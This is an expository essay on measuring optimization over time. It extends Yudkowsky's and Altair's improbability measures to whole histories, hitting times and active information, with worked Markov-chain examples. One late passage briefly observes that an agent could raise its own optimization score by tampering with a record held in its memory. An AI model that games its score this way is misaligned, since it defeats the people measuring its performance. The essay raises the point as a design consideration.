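# Measuring Optimization over Time: Scoring Whole Histories and Time-Dependent Targets

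## What does the improbability measure count, and what does it ignore about time?

In agent foundations, a field that looks for exact definitions of agents, goals and related ideas, optimization means steering a system into a small part of its possible futures. People optimize when they build a car, natural selection optimizes when it produces a wing, and on some definitions a ball optimizes when it rolls to the bottom of a valley. Researchers have not agreed on one definition, as the research group Dovetail acknowledges on its wiki page *Optimization*. Measures of optimization usually start from how improbable it is that a result at least this good would have come about without the optimizer. A car scores very high because almost no arrangement of its atoms would drive, while a coin made to land heads scores one bit.

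The improbability measure concerns one result at one moment. Many goals concern a stretch of time, such as delivering a parcel by Friday or keeping a room warm all winter. Whether the measure can apply to such goals depends on what it counts.

### From a ranking to a number of bits

The AI researcher and writer Eliezer Yudkowsky sketched the improbability measure in a blog post, *Optimization* (2008), and treated it more fully six weeks later in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). The improbability measure requires a preference ordering, which ranks outcomes from worse to better, allows ties, and does not specify how much better one outcome is than another. It also requires a measure on the space of outcomes, which gives the size of any set of outcomes. If there are finitely many outcomes, counting them is enough.

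The measure takes the set of outcomes that rank at least as high as the one that occurred, including that outcome and any ties, and divides the set's size by the size of the whole space. The result is the share of outcomes that would have been at least as good, and minus its base-2 logarithm is the score in bits. Each halving of the share adds one bit, so a one-in-a-million target scores about 20 bits. Yudkowsky takes the logarithm because the shares are usually tiny. For example, it would take far more than a trillion random reorderings of a book's letters to match a Shakespeare play.

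Suppose a system has eight equally likely states, no two of which tie. A state is a complete description of the system at one moment.

| Rank of the state reached | Share of states at least as good | Score in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 1/8 | 3 |
| 2nd | 2/8 | 2 |
| 3rd | 3/8 | 1.42 |
| 4th | 4/8 | 1 |
| 5th | 5/8 | 0.68 |
| 6th | 6/8 | 0.42 |
| 7th | 7/8 | 0.19 |
| Worst | 8/8 | 0 |

Moving up one place in the ranking adds one bit at the top and a fifth of a bit at the bottom. The difference comes only from the shares, not from how much anyone would gain by the move, which the ranking doesn't record.

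Counting works only when outcomes are finite in number and equally likely. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) therefore replaces the count with a baseline, a probability distribution over what happens if nobody acts or if somebody takes a default action. The improbability score is minus the base-2 logarithm of the baseline probability of an outcome at least as good as the actual one, so a probability of 1/4 scores 2 bits. Every score depends on the baseline, and choosing one is a separate problem.

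### What a high score means

The score measures how far into the upper tail of the baseline an outcome falls, but chance can also produce outcomes in that tail. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* defines the score of an action as the average score of the outcomes it may lead to. By that definition, a random draw from the eight states scores about 1.09 bits, so a score of one or two bits in a single trial is unremarkable.

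Yudkowsky makes the stronger claim that highly optimized events are strong evidence for an optimizer, because the score measures how surprising the event would be without one. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* compared this to a familiar fallacy about p-values. Evidence depends on how probable the actual outcome is with an optimizer as well as without one. If any optimizer that might be present would reach at least 100 bits, a 10-bit outcome is evidence against an optimizer, even though an outcome that good happens by chance only once in 1,024 tries. The objection seems right about evidence, but the score still measures how demanding the result was, which is all that the extensions to histories require.

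The score also doesn't measure effort. Another commenter imagined an AI whose only goal is that a certain coin should not land heads on its next flip. The AI vaporizes the coin, then builds a structure around a star to power continual checks that the coin is gone. Its score is about one bit.

### Absolute and relative optimization

Alex Altair, a researcher in agent foundations, reworked the measure in a series of drafts posted in March 2023, which Altair presented as unfinished. Altair's name for the score of a single state is absolute optimization. If *p*(x) is the baseline probability of all states that rank at least as high as x, then

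absolute optimization of x = −log₂ *p*(x).

This is Yudkowsky's quantity with a probability distribution in place of the count. Altair also dropped the word "preference" because, as *Order-theoretic optimization* (another page of the Dovetail wiki) explains, a system can move up a ranking even if nothing inside it has preferences. The neutral term is "state ordering".

Absolute optimization applies to a state, however the system came to be in it. To describe a change, Altair subtracts:

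relative optimization from x to y = −log₂ *p*(y) + log₂ *p*(x) = log₂ (*p*(x) / *p*(y)).

In the eight-state system, moving from the worst state to the best scores 3 bits, moving from second best to best scores 1, moving from best to second best scores −1, and staying in the same state scores 0.

The formula compares an earlier state with a later one, so time enters the measure only as the order of the two states. Altair (2023), in *Draft: The optimization toolbox*, points out that the equation for relative optimization has no term for how long the change takes. A gain of three bits therefore scores the same whether it takes a second or a century.

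### Three histories with the same score

The improbability measure ignores more than duration. A system's history, or trajectory, is the sequence of states it passes through. Here are three histories of the eight-state system over ten steps, all beginning in the worst state and ending in the best. A filled circle marks a step in the best state, and an open circle marks a step in the worst.

| History | Steps 1 to 10 | Steps in the best state | Absolute score at step 10 | Relative score, step 1 to step 10 |
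|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | ○ ● ● ● ● ● ● ● ● ● | 9 | 3 bits | 3 bits |
| Late | ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ● | 1 | 3 bits | 3 bits |
| Returning | ○ ● ● ● ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ● | 4 | 3 bits | 3 bits |

Someone who wanted the best state for as long as possible would much prefer the early history to the late one, while someone who needed it only at step 10 would be indifferent between them. The measure gives 3 bits in every row, regardless of these preferences.

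Scoring each step relative to the one before and adding up the results does not recover the difference when the baseline is fixed, because the intermediate scores cancel. The relative optimization from step 1 to step 2 is the absolute score at step 2 minus the absolute score at step 1. The next term subtracts the score at step 2, and so on, so the sum is the last state's absolute score minus the first's. The returning history gains 3 bits, loses 3 and gains 3, for a total of 3 bits.

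Altair's toolbox draft contains a similar picture, with three curves that all show strong relative optimization over the same interval. One rises exponentially. Another gets worse for a while, like an investor who spends before earning, and then overtakes the first. The third stays low until almost the end, then shoots up. Altair suggests studying the shape of the whole curve and reserving the term "optimization power" for bits per unit of time. A curve keeps the information that the endpoints lose, but comparing two curves does not by itself show which system optimized more.

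Yudkowsky's account treats time as a resource that optimization uses up. In the comments on *Optimization* (2008), Tim Tyler objected that if the measure leaves out the time taken, the number of evaluations and the resources used, the "best" algorithm will usually be an exhaustive search. The post had already answered most of this objection. It measures intelligence, which Yudkowsky defines as efficient optimization, by dividing optimization by the resources used. In a reply to another commenter, Yudkowsky distinguished optimization power, the ability to shape the world, from intelligence, the efficient use of time, computation and other means to do so.

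It is reasonable to measure achievement separately from the resources used, but this does not help with the three histories. All three systems ran for ten steps, so dividing by running time preserves the tie. Dividing by the time of first arrival separates the late history from the others, but gives the early and returning histories the same score because both arrive at step 2. Those two differ in whether the result lasted, which is part of what the system achieved and can't be measured by counting the resources it used.

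A baseline that varies with time does not distinguish the three histories either. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) proposes a separate reference distribution for each time step, obtained by running the environment with a reference agent, such as one that does nothing. This is an improvement where conditions drift, because it compares the state at step 10 with what was likely at step 10. But the three histories have the same state at step 10, so they still get the same score.

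### Success as a set of histories

Dovetail's *Optimization* lists the distance climbed up the ordering and the duration as two separate measures of how strong an optimizing history is. According to *Order-theoretic optimization*, the state ordering and the order of time are enough to tell whether a history goes upward, but saying that one history optimizes more strongly than another usually requires further structure, such as a probability measure. Probability theory already provides a suitable structure by assigning probabilities to whole histories.

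*Advances in Probabilistic Model Checking*, Kwiatkowska and Parker's tutorial on the automatic verification of random systems, explains how to calculate the probabilities of histories in Markov chains, processes in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the present one. The probability of a finite history from a given state is the product of the probabilities of its steps. An event is a set of histories, and for finite histories its probability is the sum of their probabilities. In the tutorial's six-state example, the system moves from its initial state to s₂ with probability 0.9, and from s₂ to s₄ with probability 0.5 or to s₅ with probability 0.3. The two-step histories through s₂ to s₄ and s₅ therefore have probabilities 0.45 and 0.27, and the event that consists of both has probability 0.72.

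The extension of the improbability measure is now short. Replace the outcome by a success event *E*, the set of all histories that count as success, and let the baseline *P* be a distribution over histories:

improbability score of *E* = −log₂ *P*(*E*).

If the event just described counts as success and the tutorial's chain is the baseline, the score is 0.47 bits. Yudkowsky's measure is the special case in which *E* contains every history whose state at one chosen moment ranks at least as high as the state observed then. *E* can also depend on any number of moments. "In the best state at step 10" contains all three histories from the table, while "in the best state from step 2 to step 10" contains only the early one. Adding a requirement to an event leaves a subset of it, so the baseline probability cannot rise and the score cannot fall.

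Scoring whole histories requires more specification than the original measure does. In the original measure, the state ordering and the observed state together determine which outcomes count as at least as good as the observed one. A state ordering does not determine which histories are at least as good as a given history, so someone has to specify the success event. The baseline must also specify how the state at one moment is related to the state at the next.

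A commenter on the 2008 post *Measuring Optimization Power* imagined a mechanical solver for a puzzle with eight states. One run leaves the puzzle in the best state and earns 3 bits. A second run does the same, bringing the total to 6. The commenter found it strange that repetition should make a solver more powerful, and proposed dividing by the number of runs. But 6 bits is the correct score for the event "solved after each run" if the two results would be independent without the solver, since the baseline probability is then 1/8 × 1/8 = 1/64. That assumption is sensible if somebody scrambles the puzzle between runs. If the solved puzzle is left alone between runs, it would have stayed solved anyway, so the second run adds nothing.

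### Two baselines that agree at every single step

Two simple random processes isolate this difference. In each, an observer checks a system at steps 1 to 10 and records only whether its state is in a target region, the set of states that count as success. The region has a baseline probability of 1/8 at every step. It might be the best of eight states or the top eighth of a million.

In the memoryless process, the state at each step is drawn at random, independently of all earlier states. So a system inside the target region is no more likely to be there at the next step than a system outside it.

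The persistent process tends to stay where it is. At each step, it enters the region with probability 0.01 if it is outside and leaves with probability 0.07 if it is inside. In the lecture notes *Stochastic Processes*, Rey-Bellet (2025) shows that the probability of being inside, for any such two-state chain, settles at the entry probability divided by the sum of the entry and exit probabilities, which here is 0.01/0.08, or 1/8. A chain that starts with this probability keeps it at every later step, because the probability of being inside and staying (1/8 × 0.93 = 0.11625) and the probability of being outside and entering (7/8 × 0.01 = 0.00875) add up to 0.125. The persistent process therefore starts inside the region with probability 1/8. If it had started outside, the probability of being inside would have risen gradually towards 1/8, with the gap shrinking by 8% at each step.

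| | Memoryless process | Persistent process |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of being inside at step 1 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Probability of entering, from outside, at the next step | 0.125 | 0.01 |
| Probability of leaving, from inside, at the next step | 0.875 | 0.07 |
| Probability of being inside at step 10 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Score for being inside at step 10 | 3 bits | 3 bits |

The two processes differ only in how each state affects the next, and an event that concerns only step 10 has the same probability under both.

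## Can a ranking of states be turned into a ranking of histories?

A ranking of states does not by itself determine a ranking of histories. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame*, a May 2024 post, goes through the ways to derive one from a state ranking and finds that each depends on a further choice, a "free parameter" that the state ranking does not fix.

Three five-step histories of the eight-state system show how much these choices matter. The numbers rank the states from 1 (worst) to 8 (best).

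| History | Steps 1 to 5 | Last state | Best state | Median state | Worst state | Never gets worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak | 4 8 2 2 2 | 2 | 8 | 2 | 2 | no |
| Steady | 4 4 4 5 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 | yes |
| Investing | 4 1 5 6 7 | 7 | 7 | 5 | 1 | no |

Each history comes first in at least one column.

### Judging a history by one moment

The simplest repair is to choose an end time and compare the histories by their states at that time. At step 5 the investing history ranks first, the steady history second and the peak history last, but at step 2 the order is reversed. Some goals have an end time, such as delivering a parcel by Friday, but a process that runs indefinitely has no last step.

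If such a process settles down, one can judge it by where it settles. That requires a test of convergence, which is another free parameter. Suppose the test is that the state stays the same for two steps in a row. The steady history passes at step 2 with a 4, and its later rise to 5 doesn't count. The peak history passes at step 4 with a 2, and the investing history never passes. If the test requires four steps in a row, none of the histories passes.

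### Taking a quantile

Averaging over all steps would avoid picking a moment, but the place numbers show only the order of the states, not how far apart they are. The average place is 3.6 for the peak history, 4.4 for the steady one and 4.6 for the investing one. If each state instead gets its score in bits, with all eight states equally likely, the totals are 4.26, 4.03 and 5.09. The peak history now scores higher than the steady one, although the order of the states is the same. The post calls numbering the states in order "an unjustified hack" and concludes that only quantiles are left to use, such as the best state, the worst state or the median.

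Marichal and Mesiar (2009), in *Meaningful aggregation functions mapping ordinal scales into an ordinal scale*, give the theorem behind this claim. They survey rules that combine several values into one and still pick out the same value after any renumbering that preserves the order. If such a rule also treats all the values alike, and its result never falls when one of them rises, then on an open-ended continuous scale it must always return the value at one fixed position in the order, such as the lowest, the second lowest or the highest.

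If the rule may treat steps differently, any combination of minimum and maximum operations qualifies. Examples are the state at one fixed step and the best level that the system held for three steps in a row, which is 2 for the peak history, 4 for the steady one and 5 for the investing one. The theorem also covers only rules that return a single value. Another kind of rule could compare the worst states of two histories and break ties by the second worst, which still uses only the ranking of states. There are therefore somewhat more options to choose from than the post suggests.

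The choice of quantile determines what kind of success counts. The maximum ranks the peak history first, even though that history is at 2 for three of its five steps, because reaching a high state once is enough. The minimum ranks the steady history first because that history never falls below 4. The post calls the minimum unsatisfying because the best agent is then whichever one lets the state degrade least. A note to the post suggests combining a quantile with a time window, but the window adds another parameter that can change the ranking. If only steps 3 to 5 count, the minimum is 2 for the peak history, 4 for the steady one and 5 for the investing one, so the investing history ranks first.

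Numerical values would not be enough to rank histories either. In *Recursive Reward Aggregation*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compare three paths through a small environment with a number attached to each move. The best path depends on whether one takes the sum, the mean or the maximum of these numbers.

### Requiring that no step be worse than the last

Another repair is to require that no state be worse than the one before. The steady history passes, but so does that of a system stuck in the worst state throughout. With eight states and five steps, 792 of the 32,768 possible histories pass. If each step is an independent draw from equally likely states, every history that passes scores 5.4 bits, including the stuck system's. The rule also does not rank the histories that pass.

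The investing history fails at step 2, when it drops from 4 to 1. The drop may have made the later gains possible, but a state ordering does not take that into account. As Altair stresses in *Draft: Introduction to optimization*, a state does not rank higher because it will lead to a better one. If a rocket's task is to bring samples back to Earth, samples on board on a distant planet rank no higher than samples that blew up after launch. One could rank states by their prospects instead, but that requires ranking the eventual results and forecasting how the system will behave.

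Excluding investment would leave out much of what people ordinarily call optimization. Altair even suggests that the investor's curve in the toolbox draft, which dips before it overtakes the others, could indicate an agent.

Nägele, Olle and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives using Reinforcement Learning*, studied a toy problem of this kind, in which the best way to minimize a quantity is to let it rise first. They trained programs by trial and error, rewarding some for the fall in the quantity's value between the start and the end, and others for the lowest value reached at any time. The programs rewarded for the lowest value learned much faster. On a harder task, simplifying diagrams of quantum processes, the programs judged by the end state needed about twice as many training steps to reach the best performance. Judging programs by the best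 state reached makes it easier for them to learn to pass through worse states first, but it ignores whatever happens after the best state.

Another way to allow temporary losses is to cut the history into episodes, rank each episode, and require that no episode rank lower than the one before it. Suppose an episode's rank is the rank of its worst state. The investing history then passes if it is cut after step 2, because its episodes rank 1 and then 5, but fails if it is cut after step 1, because they rank 4 and then 1. Someone has to choose where to cut and how to rank each episode, and ranking an episode is the original problem over a shorter period.

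### Pointwise dominance

One history dominates another if it is at least as good at every step and better at one or more. This comparison needs no quantile, end time or cut. Any fixed-step or quantile rule respects dominance, meaning it never ranks the dominating history lower. The no-worsening rule does not, because it fails a history that falls from 8 to 7 and stays there but passes one that stays at 1 throughout.

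But dominance leaves many pairs unranked, including every pair among the three histories above. Allmendinger, Jaszkiewicz and colleagues (2021), in *What if we Increase the Number of Objectives?*, calculate that when two options are compared on *m* criteria, the probability that one dominates the other is 1/2^(m−1), if the comparisons are independent and ties are negligible. If each time step counts as a criterion, dominance ranks 1 pair in 16 over five steps and 1 in 512 over ten. With only eight equally likely states, ties raise the share of pairs ranked over five steps to about 11%.

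Allmendinger and colleagues add that positive correlation between criteria makes dominance more common. To see how large this effect can be, compare the memoryless and persistent processes. Suppose that being inside the target region is better than being outside it, and that two independent systems follow the same process for ten steps.

| Relation between the two histories | Memoryless process | Persistent process |
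|---|---|---|
| Identical at every step | 8.5% | 64.4% |
| One dominates the other | 45.9% | 34.6% |
| Unranked | 45.7% | 1.0% |

The post leaves open when a ranking of states yields an approximately complete ranking of histories. One such condition is that systems tend to stay in the same state, at least over short periods and with only two levels of success. Dominance leaves two histories unranked only if each is ahead at some step, which rarely happens when both systems are persistent. But most pairs of persistent histories are identical, so there are few differences to rank.

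### Chance, and the step from bits to reward

The post also argues that a preference ordering alone is not enough to compare two agents' expected optimization, even at a single moment. In its example, Agent A reaches the best state with probability 0.5 and the third best with probability 0.5, while Agent B reaches the second best with probability 0.99 and the fourth best with probability 0.01.

An ordering of states can rank some lotteries. One lottery first-order stochastically dominates another if, for every state, it gives at least as high a probability of reaching that state or a better one. Agent A is more likely than the other agent to reach the best state (0.5 against 0) but less likely to reach at least the second best (0.5 against 0.99), so neither agent's lottery dominates. Fried (2019) proves in *The probability that two random points on the n-probability simplex are comparable*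 that dominance ranks two randomly chosen lotteries with probability 1/2 when there are four outcomes and 1/4 when there are eight.

A quantile can rank the remaining pairs. *Optimizing Quantiles in Preference-based Markov Decision Processes* (2016) assumes only an ordering of whole episodes and judges a strategy by a chosen quantile of its results. At the 10% quantile, agent A gets the third-best state and agent B the second best, so B wins. At the 90% quantile, A gets the best state and wins. The method needs only an ordering and a choice of quantile, but applying it to histories requires an existing ranking of histories.

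The post instead converts states into bits and takes expected values. The result depends on the baseline:

| Baseline probabilities, best to fourth best | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 1.21 bits | 0.99 bits |
| 0.24, 0.01, 0.25, 0.50 | 1.53 bits | 1.98 bits |

In the second baseline, the second-best state is rare, so reaching it scores almost as much as reaching the best, and the agents swap ranks.

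For a whole history, the post adds up the expected bits at each step:

total = Σₜ γᵗ × (expected absolute optimization at step *t*).

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less. The sum can also omit γ and stop at a chosen horizon. Either way, the best agent maximizes a sum of expected rewards, with bits as the reward. A system can also earn bits repeatedly just by staying in the same state.

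The post considers an alternative from Altair's toolbox draft called counterfactual optimization. This measure subtracts the average gain over a set of starting states from the system's own gain. If the starting state and the average are the same for every agent, these subtractions cannot change the ranking, so agents are still ranked by their expected score at one fixed time.

The post seems to go too far in concluding that the ordinal concept may not be very useful if measuring optimization always leads back to maximizing reward or value. *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup, 2024) studies preferences between probability distributions over whole histories. A theorem by von Neumann and Morgenstern specifies when such preferences amount to maximizing expected total reward. The preferences must be complete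 and transitive, and mixing both options with the same third option must never change which is better. Any option ranked between two others must also be exactly as good as some mixture of them.

Colaço Carr and colleagues prove that a best strategy exists under weaker conditions. The preferences need only be complete and transitive, and mixing in a third option must never reverse a weak preference. In one of their examples, some event is an unacceptable risk. The goal ranks strategies that never risk the event by expected value, and ranks all others by a separate rule based on the event's probability. No reward function expresses this goal, yet it has a best strategy. So reward maximization follows from summing expected bits, not from ranking as such. But the theorem assumes a ranking of distributions over histories, which is much more than a ranking of states.

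### Can the present state stand in for the past?

In a comment recorded in a note to the post, Altair rejects ever combining the values of states across a history. On this view, the goodness of later states "totally screens off" that of earlier ones, so once the later state is known, the earlier states have no further bearing on how well things went. If an agent values remembering an event, the memory is part of the agent's state of mind, so an ordering of complete states can take it into account.

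A ranking of states can be turned into a ranking of histories when the present state records everything in the past that matters. A room's temperature in March isn't enough to tell whether the room was cold in January, unless the state also includes a thermometer that stores the winter's minimum. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2019) gives the example of a reward for bringing coffee only if somebody asked for it earlier and has not yet received it. A state that records only current requests and deliveries does not determine this reward, so it must also record earlier requests that haven't been filled. For goals stated in temporal logic, an automaton can keep the necessary record.

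Nägele and colleagues show that such a record can change what an agent should do. In their two-step example, the agent tries to maximize the expected value of the lower of two rewards. The first reward is 1 or −1 with equal probability. The agent then chooses between a guaranteed 0 and a gamble that pays 1 with probability 0.9 and −2 with probability 0.1. After a 1, it should gamble, because the safe choice would lower the minimum to 0. After a −1, it should play safe, because gambling could lower the minimum but not raise it above −1. This strategy averages −0.15. An agent with no record of the first reward averages −0.2 if it always gambles and −0.5 if it always plays safe.

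They also give a general method, which adds a record of past rewards to the state and replaces each reward with the change that the latest step makes to the overall result. The new rewards then add up to the intended total. Tracking a maximum or minimum takes one extra number, and tracking a mean takes two. Storing the whole history always works, but the record then grows with every step. It can stay the same size only if the result can be computed from a fixed number of quantities updated at each step.

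For the eight-state system at step 10, the enlarged state can take the following numbers of values:

| What the state contains | Number of possible states |
|---|---|
| Current state only | 8 |
| Current state and best state so far | 36 |
| Current state and a tally of visits to each state | 91,520 |
| The complete history | 1,073,741,824 |

The tally is enough for the median or any other quantile over all ten steps.

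Someone also has to rank the enlarged states. This still requires choosing between histories, because the original ordering doesn't determine whether a system now at 2 that once reached 8 is better than one that has always been at 5. An end time is also still necessary, since every state of an endless process has later states that would screen it off.

It also matters where the record is. The post restricts its ordering to the environment, so that an agent cannot score well merely by changing its own internal state. Altair recognizes that a record in the agent's memory would then not count. If it did count, the agent could improve its score by tampering with it.

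If the record is the best state visited so far, and the enlarged ordering depends only on that record, then a system ranks at the top at step 10 if and only if it has visited the best state overall by then. Its improbability score depends on how likely the baseline was to visit that state within ten steps.

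## How improbable is it to reach a region before a deadline?

The simplest goal that concerns a stretch of time is arrival: entering the target region at least once before a deadline. The first hitting time *T* is the first step at which the state is in the region. Time-bounded reachability is the baseline probability that *T* is no later than the deadline *n*, so the improbability score for meeting the deadline is

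score = −log₂ *P*(*T* ≤ *n*).

To score an observed history, one can set *n* to the step at which it reached the region. The success event then contains every history that reaches the region at least as early, much as Yudkowsky's measure counts every outcome at least as good as the observed one. The region stays fixed throughout.

### Making the target absorbing

The standard method for finding the probability of arriving by the deadline is to make the target absorbing, so that a history that enters it never leaves, and track the probability that remains outside. Adding up the probabilities of being inside at each step doesn't work, because it counts a history once for every step it spends inside. In the running example, the sum over ten steps is 10/8, which is too large to be a probability.

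Suppose that the baseline is a Markov chain. Let **p** be the row vector of starting probabilities for the states outside the target, **Q** the matrix of transition probabilities among those states, and **1** a column of ones. Multiplying by **Q** moves the histories that are still outside forward by one step and drops those that enter. After *n* − 1 moves, **pQ**ⁿ⁻¹**1** is the probability of never having been inside, so

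*P*(*T* ≤ *n*) = 1 − **pQ**ⁿ⁻¹**1**.

In the running example "outside" can be treated as one state, so both **p** and **Q** are single numbers. The starting probability of being outside is 7/8. The probability of remaining outside is 7/8 per step in the memoryless process and 0.99 in the persistent one. By step 10 the probabilities of having arrived are therefore

- memoryless: 1 − (7/8)¹⁰ = 0.737, or 0.44 bits;
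- persistent: 1 − 7/8 × 0.99⁹ = 0.201, or 2.32 bits.

The two processes had the same score for being inside the region at step 10, but the persistent process is much less likely to reach it by step 10. Both spend an average of 1.25 of the ten steps inside. In the memoryless process, many histories reach the region, and those that do spend an average of 1.7 steps inside. In the persistent process, only a few histories reach it, but they spend an average of 6.2 steps inside.

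| Deadline | Memoryless: probability | Memoryless: score in bits | Persistent: probability | Persistent: score in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 0.125 | 3.00 | 0.125 | 3.00 |
| Step 2 | 0.234 | 2.09 | 0.134 | 2.90 |
| Step 5 | 0.487 | 1.04 | 0.159 | 2.65 |
| Step 10 | 0.737 | 0.44 | 0.201 | 2.32 |
| Step 20 | 0.931 | 0.10 | 0.277 | 1.85 |
| Step 50 | 0.999 | 0.002 | 0.465 | 1.10 |
| Step 100 | > 0.999 | < 0.001 | 0.676 | 0.56 |

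The score falls as the deadline gets later, because the baseline also has more chances to reach the target. The persistent process needs 121 steps to become as likely to arrive as the memoryless process is in ten. The score approaches zero if every baseline history eventually arrives, but it levels off at 0.42 bits if a quarter of them get stuck where they can never reach the target and the rest all arrive.

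How fast the score can fall as the deadline gets longer is also limited. If the baseline probability of being inside the region is the same at every step, the probability of arriving within *n* steps is at most *n* times that probability, however the steps depend on each other. A deadline of *n* steps therefore lowers the single-step score by at most log₂ *n* bits, so a very improbable target keeps a high score even with a long deadline. One check per second for a century is about 3.2 billion checks, which lower the score by at most 32 bits, so a 100-bit target would still score at least 68.

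The score also depends on the starting point. The early, late and returning histories of the eight-state system all began outside the target. If the baseline must also begin outside, arrival by step 10 scores 0.52 bits in the memoryless process and 3.53 bits in the persistent one.

### Active information, with and without stopping

The improbability score measures how demanding an event is. Active information measures how much more often a particular system achieves it. William Dembski and the engineer Robert Marks set out the measure in a journal article on search algorithms. If a blind search succeeds with probability *p* and the search under study with probability *q*, then

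active information = log₂ (*q*/*p*).

A system that always succeeds gets the full improbability score, one that does no better than the baseline gets zero, and one that does worse gets a negative number. Dembski and Marks (2009), in *Conservation of Information in Search*, illustrate the definition with a lock that has five wheels of ten digits. Eight different guesses open it with probability 8 in 100,000, which is 13.6 bits. Someone who knows that all the digits are even has only 3,125 combinations to choose from, so eight guesses succeed with probability 8 in 3,125, or 8.6 bits. Knowing that the digits are even is therefore worth 5 bits, the difference between the two figures.

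Díaz-Pachón and Hössjer (2022), in *Assessing, Testing and Estimating the Amount of Fine-Tuning*, extend active information to processes that run for some time. Their process starts with a random draw from a null distribution *P*₀ and then takes *t* steps of a Markov chain. A parameter θ determines how strongly the chain favors better states, and at θ = 0 it has no preference. They consider two ways of succeeding, both with the same denominator:

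- in the target *A* at time *t* (their Proposition 2): log [*P*(*X*ₜ ∈ *A*) / *P*₀(*A*)];
- stopping on arrival (Proposition 3): log [*P*(*T* ≤ *t*) / *P*₀(*A*)].

Here *t* counts moves after the initial draw, so step 10 of the running example is *t* = 9. The second quantity is never smaller than the first, because a process that is in the target at time *t* must have arrived by then. The first starts at zero and tends to a limit that depends on θ. The second never decreases, and it tends to −log *P*₀(*A*) for every θ if the chain can get from any state to any other. This limit is the highest value that active information can take. It is the improbability score of a single draw, which Díaz-Pachón and Hössjer call functional information.

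One of Díaz-Pachón and Hössjer's examples is a "molecular machine" with five parts, each of which either works or doesn't. The target is the one state out of 32 in which all five work. They give its functional information as 3.47 nats (5 bits) if beneficial and harmful mutations are equally common. If harmful ones are twice as common, a complete machine is rarer under the null distribution and the figure rises to 5.09 nats (7.3 bits).

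At each time step a mutation switches one randomly chosen part on or off, and it either dies out or spreads to the whole population. Without selection, every mutation spreads. Suppose instead that every additional working part improves the machine and that θ is 2.5, a value that Díaz-Pachón and Hössjer also use. Mutations that repair a part then always spread, while those that break one spread with probability 0.61. Their formulas give these results after ten steps:

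| | No selection (θ = 0) | Selection (θ = 2.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a complete machine at time 10 | 0.031 | 0.092 |
| Probability of a complete machine at some time up to 10 | 0.262 | 0.386 |
| Active information at time 10 | 0 bits | 1.55 bits |
| Active information with stopping | 3.07 bits | 3.63 bits |

### Credit for waiting

The last row is odd because a population under no selection gets 3.07 bits, most of what the population under selection gets. The average wait for a complete machine is 37 steps, and given enough steps the blind process approaches the full 5 bits. In the running example, a process that follows the memoryless baseline and stops on arrival gets 2.56 of the possible 3 bits by step 10.

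Díaz-Pachón and Hössjer state that stopping increases active information even at θ = 0. Their reason is that stopping uses knowledge of the target, since a process that stops on arrival must be able to detect that it has arrived. That ability is real, but it stays the same as the number of steps increases, while the score keeps growing. The score grows because its numerator includes every chance to reach the target, while its denominator includes only one.

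Whether this is a mistake depends on the success event. If the goal is to be in the target at time *t*, a process that holds on to its first success really does achieve it more often than one that drifts in and out. The formula with stopping measures that advantage correctly, as long as the null distribution also describes the drifting process at time *t*. But if the goal is to arrive by the deadline, the baseline can do that without stopping, and it should have the same number of chances:

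active information by the deadline = log₂ [*P*(*T* ≤ *n*) / *P*₀(*T* ≤ *n*)],

where *P*₀ is now the distribution of whole baseline histories. A process that follows the baseline gets exactly zero at every deadline. One that always arrives in time gets the improbability score of the deadline, so the two measures fit together again. Suppose that a system reaches the target by step 10 with probability 0.9. Dividing by the chance of success in one draw gives 2.85 bits under either baseline. Dividing by the baseline's own chance by step 10 gives 0.29 bits against the memoryless process and 2.17 against the persistent one.

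For the molecular machine, selection accounts for 0.56 bits after the correction. This is less than the 1.55 bits for having a complete machine at time 10, partly because selection also helps preserve a complete machine, which doesn't affect whether the machine is first completed before the deadline.

Dembski and Marks's article already had the same problem. Their lock example is sound because both probabilities allow eight guesses. But in a later passage on repeated queries, they compare *Q* blind guesses with a single one and find about log₂ *Q* bits of active information, so two guesses earn 1 bit and 1,024 earn 10. The computer scientist Tom English objected to this in a blog post, *Work is not information* (2009). He imagines guessing a DNA sequence of 300 bases by rolling a four-sided die, then repeating the procedure 1,000 times. The repetitions would earn about 10 bits by Dembski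 and Marks's approximation. They make success more likely, but they use no more knowledge of the problem than the first attempt did. English later conceded that the procedure wasn't wholly uninformed, since the searcher knew the sequence's length, but this doesn't affect the point about repetition.

Dembski and Marks (2010) offer a remedy in a later paper, *The Search for a Search*, where they treat *Q* different guesses as a single draw from the space of all sequences of *Q* different guesses. If there is one correct answer among *N*, the blind probability becomes *Q*/*N* instead of 1/*N*, so a search gets no credit for repetition alone. They also allow any probability distribution as the reference. The corrected formula is an instance of this general definition in which each draw is a whole history. Díaz-Pachón and Hössjer likewise apply active information to histories whose total reward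 exceeds a threshold.

*The Famine of Forte* (Montañez, 2016) avoids rewarding repetition in another way. It averages the probability of success over all the queries and compares that average with the chance of success in one uniform draw. A blind search then scores zero however long it runs. But the average measures how often a search is in the target rather than whether it gets there. A search that always misses nine times and always succeeds on the tenth has an average of 1/10. If the target fills 1/8 of the space, that search scores −0.32 bits, although it always meets a ten-query deadline. Comparing the two hitting probabilities is therefore better for measuring arrival by a deadline.

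Montañez uses the average to prove that, for targets of a given size, any particular algorithm gets *b* bits or more on at most a fraction 2⁻ᵇ of search problems. *Decomposable Probability-of-Success Metrics in Algorithmic Search* (2020) extends several results of this type to a broader class of measures, including the overall probability of success.

### The dispute over intelligent design

Active information has a controversial history because Dembski is a leading proponent of intelligent design, the view that life shows evidence of a designer. Tellgren, an early critic, noted in *Comments on Dembski-Marks's "active information"* (2007) that the new terms were logarithms of probabilities renamed as information. That is true, and it is also true of the improbability score. The objection is to what the name suggests and doesn't affect the arithmetic.

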